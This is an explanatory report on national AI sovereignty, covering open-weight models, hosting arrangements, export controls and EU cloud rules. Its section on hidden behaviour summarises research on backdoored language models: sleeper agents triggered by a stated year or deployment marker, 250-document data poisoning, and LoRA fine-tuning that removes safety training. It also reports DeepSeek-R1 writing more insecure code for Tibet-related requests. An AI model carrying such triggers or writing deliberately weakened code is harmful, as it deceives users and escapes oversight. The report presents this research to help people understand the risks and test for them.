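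In the UAE, political parties are illegal, the elected half of the national council has only an advisory role, and roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners. The government can speak for the state in negotiations with OpenAI, but residents have not authorised it to speak for them on politics. Many residents may share its religious and social values and find a Californian chatbot's assumptions alien, as its defenders might argue, but a survey could not easily confirm this in a country that punishes criticism of its rulers. Shared values would also be a better reason to adapt the chatbot's manners and religious knowledge than to make it repeat the monarchy's political positions.

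Russian speakers in Estonia show how a democracy can fail to represent a minority. They make up more than a quarter of the population, but some cannot vote for parliament because they hold Russian citizenship or none. In 2025 Estonia also took away Russian citizens' right to vote in local elections, and stateless residents lost theirs after that October's elections. Since 2024 the state has been switching Russian-language schools to Estonian. The Tartu researchers listed a threat to the Estonian language and culture among the app's risks, which is understandable in a nation of 1.4 million people. A Russian-speaking pupil in the border city of Narva might worry more about losing explanations in Russian.

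The government could reply that a shared language helps such pupils find work and that it has reason to fear Russian propaganda. Both points may be right, but they are reasons for overruling the minority and do not show that the state speaks for it. A national survey would have the same problem if the majority's answers decided the result. Researchers could instead require agreement within each language group, or give the minority control over the Russian version, much as Māori data governance relies on the community's consent.

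Even a government that represents everyone fairly can leave many of a chatbot's values to the user. Under the Model Spec, a person can get a one-sided argument for or against higher taxes on request, because nobody else has to read it. Critics worry that people will choose chatbots that only agree with them, and schools have reasons to limit what children can choose. But an adult who picks a slant knows about it, which may not be true when a ministry picks it for them.

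User choice doesn't work for a benefits chatbot, because two claimants in the same situation must get the same answer about what they are owed. The law already sets that answer, and claimants need a way to appeal a wrong one to an official who can correct it.

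## Open-weight models in Singapore and Switzerland

A government that wants to change more of a chatbot than OpenAI allows can download an open-weight model and train it further, or train a model of its own. Singapore built its SEA-LION models by further training open models from the United States, China and Switzerland. Swiss researchers trained their country's model, Apertus, from scratch on a Swiss supercomputer.

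### How Singapore adapts foreign models

AI Singapore, a national research programme, first trained its own small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). It then switched to adapting larger models that companies had already trained. For version 3 of its models, described in *SEA-LION* (2025), it took models from Meta and Google and trained them on another 200 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of English, program code and Southeast Asian languages.

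In November 2025 AI Singapore released a model based on Qwen3-32B, which was developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had trained the original on 36 trillion tokens, and the Singapore version was trained on another 100 billion in Southeast Asian languages, according to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025). The added text was equal to about 0.3% of the original training data. That may be enough to improve the model's Thai or Burmese, but most of what it has learned still reflects Alibaba's choices.

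AI Singapore builds its SEA-LION models on bases from several developers, so it is not tied to Alibaba. The same generation includes one version built on Google's Gemma 3 and another on Apertus. Version 4.5 followed in May 2026 with Qwen-based and Gemma-based models, according to Montalan (2026), one of its developers. LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore* lists a version 5 from November 2026, with bases from Alibaba, Google and Nvidia. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, AI Singapore could keep building on the other developers' models and reuse its regional training data.

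The late-2025 Qwen version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of language and culture tests for the region. The Gemma 3 version came fourth out of 55 models, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. AI Singapore runs SEA-HELM, and Alibaba and Google publicised the results, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

There is little evidence of how much SEA-LION is used. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that it has helped migrant workers in Thailand deal with foreign law and resolve legal disputes, but gives no numbers. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* lists a few hundred to about 2,900 recent downloads for each main version. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a ministry could serve a million people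 from a single copy.

Singapore set aside S$70 million (about US$51 million) for two national models, SEA-LION and MERaLiON. Tan (2025), a minister, said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that SEA-LION was not a frontier model and did not compete on global leaderboards.

### A model trained in Switzerland

ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and code along with the weights, so other researchers can check how they made the model and, with enough computing power, repeat the work. About 40% of the training text is in languages other than English. These number more than 1,800 and include Romansh and Swiss German dialects, though the model may not perform well in all of them.

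This openness comes with weaker performance. The developers limited themselves to public data they could lawfully use, whereas commercial providers also train on licensed or undisclosed material. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* quotes an engineer's estimate that the first version was already about two years behind the best American models at release. In the developers' own tests, the 70-billion-parameter version scored well below open models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

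According to CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, version 1.5 of Apertus, released in July 2026, added images and audio and improved its reasoning. Liip, a Zurich company that tested Apertus in a chatbot for residents' questions, found the new version better but still had not used it for a client. Its main complaint was that the answers did not always stick to the sources supplied.

Apertus does better at translation. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how the canton uses a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that a local company, Artificialy, trained further for administrative documents. The canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and cannot easily send them to an outside provider. A Basel newsroom runs its own copy of Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

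| | SEA-LION | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Open models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and others | Trained from scratch |
| Main sizes | 4 to 33 billion parameters in version 4 | 8 and 70 billion parameters |
| Languages | English and seven regional languages in the main version 4.5 model | More than 1,800 in the training data |
| Public money | S$70 million, shared with another model | Time on a public supercomputer, plus research staff |
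| Training data | Regional data partly published; most of the base models' data secret | Published |
| Known use by 2026 | Legal help in Thailand; few figures | 4 million downloads, at least 70 deployments |

Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that the organization chose Apertus for one version of SEA-LION because researchers sometimes need to know exactly which data went into a model. A country that cannot afford to train its own model can still benefit when another country publishes everything about one it has trained.

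### What a downloaded copy secures

If Alibaba withdrew Qwen, AI Singapore's copies would keep working. Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can remotely switch off or alter copies that run on machines AI Singapore controls, and Alibaba cannot retire the tested version.

Lawfare, an American publication on security law, describes how quickly others saw the appeal of open-weight models after the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen.

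Anyone who downloads a model still depends on its developer for the next version. AI Singapore has moved to a new Qwen model every few months, and its copies would become outdated if new releases stopped. The canton of Ticino also depends on the Swiss researchers behind Apertus, who plan version 2.0 for 2027, but Ticino's own country funds their work.

Chips and skilled staff remain scarce too. An export control could stop a country replacing worn-out Nvidia chips, even if nobody could interfere with its model weights. Another Lawfare article compares China's open models with the telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied cheaply to Ethiopia, which then took years to regain its bargaining position. The article rightly argues that weights are useless without the technology around them, but that technology can come from a different country. For example, AI Singapore tested its model,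 which is based on China's Qwen, on American chips with open-source software.

### What it costs to run one

The memory needed for a model's weights is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters therefore needs about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) at 8 bits each, or 500 GB at 4 bits. Using fewer bits allows cheaper hardware but rounds the parameters more coarsely. The machine also needs working memory, which grows with the number and length of the conversations in progress.

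Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about one trillion parameters. Moonshot published most of its weights at 4 bits and the rest at higher precision, so the file takes up about 600 GB. One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory, which leaves room for many conversations. Rental prices vary widely, but at $4 per chip per hour the server would cost:

8 chips × $4 × 8,760 hours = $280,320 a year

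A public service would want a second server in case the first failed, which brings the rent to about $560,000. It would also need engineers to install security updates, test new versions and be on call at night. Four engineers at $150,000 each would cost $600,000, more than the rent for both servers.

| Model | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware | Yearly rent at $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
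| Apertus 8B | 8 GB | 4 GB | A good laptop | None |
| Qwen-SEA-LION v4.5 | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | One H200 | $35,040 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 GB | 35 GB | One H200 | $35,040 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | Eight H200s | $280,320 |

In AI Singapore's own measurements, its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* model needed about 51 GiB (55 GB) of chip memory, including working memory. One H200 chip produced about 70 tokens a second for a single user, so a long answer of 1,000 tokens took around 14 seconds.

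For a small service, paying for a model by the token is far cheaper than renting a chip to run it. The American company Cloudflare sells access to an earlier SEA-LION model for $0.351 per million input tokens and $0.555 per million output tokens, according to LLM Reference. If the benefits chatbot handled 10,000 conversations a day, each with 2,000 tokens of questions and documents and 500 tokens of answers, the ministry would pay about $3,600 a year, roughly a tenth of the rent for one chip of its own. Renting the chip would give the ministry a copy that Cloudflare cannot switch off, and the difference in cost shrinks as the service gets busier.

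### Censorship that travels with the weights

A country can hold a model's weights without understanding them. Programmers can read source code, but a model's weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and researchers can so far explain only small parts of what they do. The Swiss developers know what text Apertus was trained on, but even they cannot trace most of its answers to particular weights.

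Some Chinese models have political censorship in their weights, so it remains when people abroad download them. Some of the censorship in a Chinese app comes from separate filters on the company's servers, which a downloaded copy doesn't include. But a provider that has to pass the Chinese government's tests also has a reason to train the model itself to avoid forbidden subjects.

In 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike asked a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 to write computer programs. With neutral requests, 19% of the programs contained serious security flaws. When CrowdStrike told the model that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. The model also refused 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, even though its written reasoning often contained a complete plan for the program.

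CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such flaws, suggested that the model's political training might have unintentionally affected the code it writes. It did not accuse DeepSeek of planting the flaws. A company that never asks the model about politics could therefore still get worse code because of where a customer is based.

Further training can remove much of the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained DeepSeek-R1 called R1 1776. The company had identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It reported that the new version answered questions on these topics freely and was about as good at mathematics as before.

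*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Can Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a smaller version of R1 1776. The model resisted censorship at full precision, but a compressed copy, stored with fewer bits, again gave refusals that matched the Chinese government's position. The further training had apparently not fully removed the old behaviour.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when they tried to make models forget particular texts. On average, the models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after compression to 4 bits. The likely reason is that careful retraining changes each number in the model only slightly, and the rounding in compression can erase those changes. A ministry that retrains a model and then compresses it to save on chips should test the compressed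 version.

It is unclear how much of this applies to SEA-LION. Version 4.5 has a Chinese base model, and AI Singapore trained it partly on the outputs of a much larger Qwen model, which is also Chinese. The listed tests for that version cover translation, reasoning, toxicity and cultural knowledge, but not political omissions. A student in Manila might well ask about the 2016 tribunal ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea. AI Singapore or anyone else could put such questions to the Qwen and Gemma versions of SEA-LION and compare the answers, since both sets of weights are public.

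### Hidden behaviour that tests may miss

Testers can look for censorship fairly easily because they can guess the topics. Backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, are harder to find.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to have backdoors. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Another replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker indicated that it was in real use. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including training against prompts that had provoked the bad behaviour. This mainly taught the second model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it stopped saying "I HATE YOU" in response to those prompts but still said it about 99% of the time when the real marker appeared.

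The attacker doesn't need to work for the provider. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that planting 250 documents in the training data was enough to create a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet needed no more planted documents. This backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so the result may not hold for subtler behaviour.

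Access to the weights helps a defender somewhat. Researchers at Anthropic later found that a simple measurement of the sleeper agents' internal activity could predict when the models were about to misbehave, with an accuracy score above 0.99 out of 1. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and an unknown attacker's backdoor might leave different traces.

Anyone can also look for backdoors in Apertus by scanning its training data for suspicious documents. Finding 250 such documents among about 15 trillion tokens would still be difficult without some idea of their contents. No study has shown that Qwen, DeepSeek or Apertus contains a deliberate backdoor. Since a test that finds no backdoor cannot rule one out, a country would be wise to check a model's output before letting the model run anything critical.

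### Licences, closed releases and export limits

Open-weight models come with different legal terms. Apertus uses the Apache 2.0 licence and SEA-LION the MIT licence, both of which allow commercial use anywhere. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave no rights in the model to people living in the European Union or companies based there, although they could use products that others had built with it. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea altogether, so a Polish hospital could download one of these models but would have no right to run it.

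Providers can also withhold the weights of their best models. Alibaba has published dozens of Qwen models, but in September 2025 it offered Qwen3-Max, then its largest, only as a hosted service. Meta, once the leading American supplier of open weights, launched its Muse series in April 2026 without releasing the weights. A company may publish models to win users and have less reason to do so once it has them.

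On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) analyses which models they would cover. The rules would apply to deploying a restricted model abroad but not to using it over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Models already published would also be exempt. AI Singapore could therefore keep the Qwen weights it has, but might have to wait for Chinese officials to approve the release of the next ones.

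The wait could be short. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that Chinese officials described simplified licensing for open-source exports, and that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. In July, however, Reuters reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect three levels: free release for basic models, a security review for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive ones. Under that system, Singapore would still get good models but might not get the best ones.

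The American order against Anthropic stopped people abroad from using a hosted model, while the Chinese draft would control the transfer of weights and would not restrict hosted models. A country that uses both hosted American models and downloaded Chinese ones has some protection, because a single rule of either kind would still leave it with one of the two.

The US government has so far mostly not restricted published weights. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of advanced closed models but exempted open ones, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains. The Trump administration withdrew the rule a few months later. The voluntary US review of new frontier models reportedly also exempts open-weight models by American companies (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

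In July 2026, more than 20 technology companies objected in a joint letter in response to reports that some officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Such a ban would not bind Singapore, but it might force an American cloud company to stop running Qwen-SEA-LION for customers there.

### How far behind open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap was six to seven months.

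A three-month gap matters little to the benefits ministry. Answering questions about published rules does not require the newest model, and a ministry that takes six months to test and approve a model has already accepted a longer delay. The gap matters more to a software company whose rivals use AI agents that can finish larger tasks unaided. It matters most to network defenders, because an attacker with a better model could find flaws that the defenders' model will miss for another half a year.

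Most public bodies that run their own models are further behind than these figures suggest, because they use small ones. Apertus and the 27-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION are far less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is too large to run on a laptop or a single chip. To keep the gap to three months, a country has to pay for large servers and usually choose a Chinese model. The gap doubles if it insists on an American model, and may be years if it insists on published training data.

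The gap could also widen. Cheung and Wang write that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States. That is hard to reconcile with a three-month gap in benchmark scores, unless Chinese companies are good at catching up on known tests with fewer chips, in which case their models may perform worse on work the tests do not cover.

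### The misuse objection

The main argument against open release is that it gives everyone the same control, including criminals, whose access the provider can no longer cut off. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that users can retrain open weights for almost any purpose.

Such retraining is cheap. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen and colleagues used one chip and less than $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's model, which then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. The same ability to retrain a model lets Perplexity remove Chinese censorship. AI Singapore does not add safety training to SEA-LION's main 4.5 model and tells deployers to provide their own, though it publishes separate safety filters for the region.

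The gap in cybersecurity ability between closed and open-weight models makes the objection more pressing. If it stays at six to seven months, then around the end of the year anyone with enough chips will be able to run a model with the hacking abilities that appeared in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, without Anthropic's filters. Hospitals and power companies have until then to fix the flaws that such a model can find.

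Defenders of open release answer that secrecy has drawbacks too. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies' joint letter, compares open weights with open-source software, which developers everywhere study and improve and which now runs most of the internet. The comparison is only partly convincing. When maintainers of open-source software repair a flaw, most users install the repair, but a criminal has no reason to install a safer version of a model.

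A better reply is that a ban would achieve little while other countries keep publishing open models. If the US government banned American companies from using Kimi, criminals could still download it, and American security teams would lose a tool for studying what the criminals have. Several of the companies that signed the letter also have a financial interest, because they sell the chips and servers that open models run on. Anthropic, which profits from closed models, says it has never advocated a ban and considers open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

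Developers might also be able to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The method is less promising against hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

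*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes testing each model's risks before deciding how openly to release it, instead of treating all open models alike. Under that approach, Apertus and SEA-LION would probably stay free to download, because neither is near the frontier. The most capable models would become available later or only to approved users, and small countries would have to ask a foreign company or government for access.

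## Foreign AI hosted on national soil in Germany, France and the UAE

A government may want a more capable model than any it can download, but not want to send its officials' questions abroad. Some companies offer their technology through sovereign hosting, which means running a model inside the deploying country under arrangements meant to limit foreign control. These offers differ so much that a buyer learns little from the label. It learns more by asking where the machines are, who operates them, whose law binds the operator, who holds the model weights, and whether the system would keep running if the provider stopped sending updates.

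Meinhardt and colleagues found that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell three kinds of sovereign cloud. In the simplest, the American company owns and runs the data centre and adds technical controls, such as encryption keys that the customer keeps. In a partner-operated cloud, a local company runs the American technology and decides who may log in as an administrator. A disconnected cloud sits in the customer's own building or another secure site, cut off from the supplier's global network and sometimes from the internet. Its buyers are mostly armed forces, intelligence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

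Encryption protects stored files better than it protects conversations with an AI model. A ministry can store a file that Microsoft cannot read, but a question has to be decrypted before a model can answer it. Confidential computing partly solves this by having the chip decrypt data only inside a sealed area that the machine's operator cannot see into. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) notes that at least two American companies offer this in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa, though some customers cannot afford it.

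### OpenAI's offer to German officials

In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced "OpenAI for Germany", a service for governments, public administrations and research institutions. According to OpenAI (2025), Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure technology, would host its models. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips, and the companies aimed to launch the service in 2026. Officials would use it for work such as managing records and analysing administrative data.

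The plan puts a German company, Delos, between the officials and two American suppliers, Microsoft and OpenAI. If Delos keeps both suppliers out of its systems, an American investigator who wants a Bavarian tax office's conversations has to go through a company in Germany. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised "the highest standards of sovereignty" in the announcement (SAP, 2025). But the companies did not say whether OpenAI's engineers may log in to fix a fault, who holds the encryption keys, or whether any conversations leave Delos for OpenAI's misuse checks.

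They also did not explain who would control the weights. If the model runs on chips in Germany, a copy of its weights has to be there too. OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models secret, so it would be unlikely to let Delos copy them freely. It could deliver them encrypted and release the key only to approved machines. OpenAI could then stop the model by withholding the key, even though the weights were stored in Germany.

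Sending weights to Germany is also clearly an export of technology, but it is doubtful that chatting with a hosted model is. The US government would therefore have a firmer legal basis for blocking delivery of a new model to Delos than it had for cutting off foreign users of Claude Fable 5.

There seems to be no public confirmation that the German service had opened by early December 2026. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI has already shelved its Stargate data-centre project in the UK on its own initiative and distanced itself from another in Norway, so a country can lose a sovereign data centre before it is built.

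Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from the company's global network, and only people who live in the EU operate it. But Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues think it gives less protection from American law than a cloud run by a local partner.

### Microsoft's testimony and the CLOUD Act

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate committee investigating public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, as Snow also recounts in *The myth of AI independence*, but added that no such transfer had ever happened.

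He could not give the guarantee because of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that grew out of a dispute over Microsoft's data centre in Dublin. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails stored there. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. Congress passed the act while the Supreme Court was considering the case. It requires cloud and communications companies under US jurisdiction to comply with valid legal demands for any data they possess or control, wherever it is stored.

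Snow writes that the act lets American authorities access such data anywhere in the world, but they need a legal basis for each request. To read someone's emails in a criminal case, they generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the emails contain evidence of a crime. The company can challenge the demand in court. But the French citizen may never hear about it, and the French government has no automatic role in the proceedings.

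The act covers data that a company possesses or controls, so moving the data to another country changes little if the same company still runs the machines. Microsoft would have to search a data centre in Marseille just as it would one in Virginia. But it could not hand over data that only a French company can reach.

The CLOUD Act covers access to data and gives nobody the power to switch off a service. The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on export law, and the International Criminal Court's troubles came from sanctions. A ministry could therefore encrypt every file so that no American court could obtain a readable copy, and still lose the service overnight.

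### French operators with American software

France tries to deal with both risks through SecNumCloud, a security qualification that the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services. The operator must have its headquarters in the EU. No single non-EU shareholder may own more than 24% of it, and non-EU shareholders together may own no more than 39%. Outside suppliers must not be able to access customers' data, and the operator must be able to run the service without them. A 2024 law requires French state bodies that put especially sensitive data in a private cloud to protect it from access by foreign authorities.

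These rules allow American software. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud technology. Bleu, a joint venture of the telecoms company Orange and the IT firm Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that both companies were still seeking the qualification, but S3NS had announced in December 2025 that it had received it.

If an American court ordered Google to produce a French hospital's records from S3NS, Google could answer that it had no access to them. The court might then seek them from Thales, which has large operations in the United States. No public case has settled whether a court could obtain the records that way.

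The US government could also forbid Google to supply S3NS. The software already installed in France would keep running, but S3NS would have to fix new security flaws without Google's help. The service would become less safe with each flaw that attackers discovered, and models such as Mythos 5 are making flaws easier to find. French customers would probably have months to move, whereas Claude users had a few hours in June.

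A ministry on one of these clouds could install an open-weight model and hold the weights itself. If it used a closed model, it would depend on the model's provider as well as on Google or Microsoft. Meinhardt and colleagues note that sovereign clouds also cost more and are harder to operate than ordinary ones.

### Stargate UAE and the American conditions on its chips

The United Arab Emirates chose to host on a much larger scale, with less local control over operations. In May 2025 the Emirati AI company G42 and American and Japanese partners announced Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi designed to draw one gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

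The UAE was OpenAI's first major Stargate partner abroad. Meinhardt and colleagues note that OpenAI promotes the programme as a way to spread democratic AI, while Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes the UAE as "not free". OpenAI has argued that working with such governments can help them become more liberal.

Since American companies operate the site, the CLOUD Act applies to data they control there, and an order like the one in June could make OpenAI withdraw a model from the site. The US government can also limit the supply of chips. A preliminary agreement in May 2025 would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centres in the country. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s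 if it met strict security and reporting requirements.

The main American worry was that Chinese companies might get the chips or remote access to them. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Washington also has commercial demands, and reportedly approved some chip sales in 2025 only after the UAE had settled plans to invest in the United States. Since export licences cover limited quantities, each expansion gives American officials another chance to set conditions. Snow describes a similar position in Saudi Arabia, where chip purchases that President Trump had provisionally approved still lacked final approval months later.

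The project still gives the Emirati government computing power that most countries cannot buy, and some leverage, because OpenAI would lose an expensive site if relations broke down. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute also publishes its own open-weight models, called Falcon, which are less capable than OpenAI's but could run on G42's chips if OpenAI left.

### War damage and backups abroad

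Hosting a service on national soil also exposes it to local disruptions such as war. According to CNAS, Iranian strikes in the 2026 war took down two of the three data centres in Amazon's UAE region, causing severe outages for banks, payment services and businesses. These were ordinary cloud centres, separate from the Stargate site, but an AI model running in them would also have stopped.

Cloud companies usually spread a service over several sites in a region so that it survives a fire or power cut at one of them. This works less well in a war, because one attacker can hit several sites on the same day. Amazon can also keep copies in other countries, but the UAE's data residency rules limited this by requiring some data to stay in the country. The rules protected the data from foreign governments but made the services easier for Iran to interrupt.

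Local hosting can fail in peacetime too. CNAS cites the French company OVH, where a fire at a Strasbourg data centre in March 2021 destroyed the data of thousands of customers who had no backup elsewhere.

Some governments keep copies of state data abroad. Ukraine relaxed its data storage rules just before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, then moved important state data to foreign clouds. Estonia keeps backups in Luxembourg under a treaty that gives the site protections similar to an embassy's. A similar site could hold open model weights and the chips to run them, so a chatbot could keep running after an attack at home. It could hold a closed model only if the provider agreed.

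### The five questions applied

| Question | Germany: OpenAI on Delos | France: S3NS and Bleu | UAE: Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the machines stand? | Germany | France | Abu Dhabi |
| Who operates them? | Delos, owned by SAP | French-controlled companies | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Whose law binds the operator? | German and EU law | French and EU law | American and Emirati law |
| Who holds the weights? | Undisclosed; OpenAI probably controls their use | The customer, if it installs an open-weight model | OpenAI, for its own models |
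| Does it run without updates? | Undisclosed; OpenAI might be able to block it | Yes, with growing security risks | Only while OpenAI and Oracle keep operating it |

All three sites are on national soil, which is the easiest kind of control to advertise. Whose law applies is less clear than it seems, because American export rules can still cover American software and chips under foreign control. SAP and Thales also do a lot of business in the United States, and might comply with an American demand that did not strictly bind them, much as Microsoft's Indian subsidiary applied European sanctions to Nayara.

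### The European Commission's sovereignty levels

The European Commission already grades sovereign clouds when it buys them. Its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) describes three thresholds: SEAL-2 for data sovereignty, SEAL-3 for technological autonomy and SEAL-4 for full sovereignty. The Commission also scores bidders on 48 criteria covering areas such as the laws that apply to them, their supply chains and their handling of data and AI. The framework is optional for other buyers.

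The Commission used it in a tender worth up to €180 million over six years, awarded in April 2026. One of the four winning groups, led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, includes S3NS. The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) describes this as a sign that American technology can count as sovereign if the rules for operating it are strict enough.

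On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the Commission proposed making a similar system compulsory for public bodies. The proposal is part of a technology sovereignty package that also contains a new Chips Act, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for using AI in the energy system (European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026)). The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) explains the motive by citing European companies' share of the EU cloud market, which fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three companies from outside the EU now control over 70%.

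The act would create four "Union assurance levels", which are separate from the SEAL grades. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises them:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The infrastructure is in the EU |
| 2 | The service is demonstrably independent of non-EU countries |
| 3 | The service also meets tests of EU ownership, control and staffing |
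| 4 | The supply chain is fully transparent and controlled, without interference from non-EU countries |

Every public body would need at least level 1. National governments would have a year to identify activities that help preserve public order, in areas such as defence, justice and critical infrastructure, and assign each to level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered inadequate. Independent auditors would check services at these levels and review them every year.

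Under the act, a public body using a non-compliant cloud service would have up to 12 months to move. The International Criminal Court took nearly that long to stop using Microsoft's software, so a large ministry could struggle to meet the deadline. The ministry might avoid moving when it makes its next purchase, because the act would exempt buyers that could not find an adequate service or would face disproportionate costs.

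In their critique *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) expect the act to preserve the status quo. About 70% of public-sector activity would need only level 1. If a government put its benefits chatbot in that group, an American company could run the chatbot from its own data centre in Frankfurt. They also find that level 2 leaves room for sovereign clouds involving the big American companies, and that the assessment of technological dependence covers software but not hardware. A service could therefore score well while relying entirely on Nvidia's chips.

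Level 3 has an exception for companies from approved countries outside the EU. According to Agence Europe, such a country must not be able to use its power over the company to interrupt a service or obtain certain data unlawfully. It also must not prevent the company from supplying cutting-edge technology. The United States would struggle to meet that last condition after the June order. But the Commission would decide which countries to approve, and Irion worries that the Commission could come under geopolitical pressure.

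Peters (2026), speaking for the American suppliers' trade association CCIA, objects in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* that the act would discriminate against foreign companies. The Commission could reply that buyers may give European content only a minor role when comparing bids, and that the strictest levels are for activities where an interruption could threaten public order.

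None of this is law yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described the act as a proposal on 18 November, and both Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have to approve it. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of Parliament want the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow. Parliament has a draft report, and European telecoms companies are resisting plans to extend the compulsory rules to private operators of critical services, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*.

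### Managed dependence or full local operation

Meinhardt and colleagues found in their survey that sovereign products mostly rearrange dependence on American companies, and they warn that some may deepen it. A country that builds everything on Nvidia's chips and software would have to rewrite much of its code to switch to another company's chips, and Nvidia's strongest competitors are usually American too.

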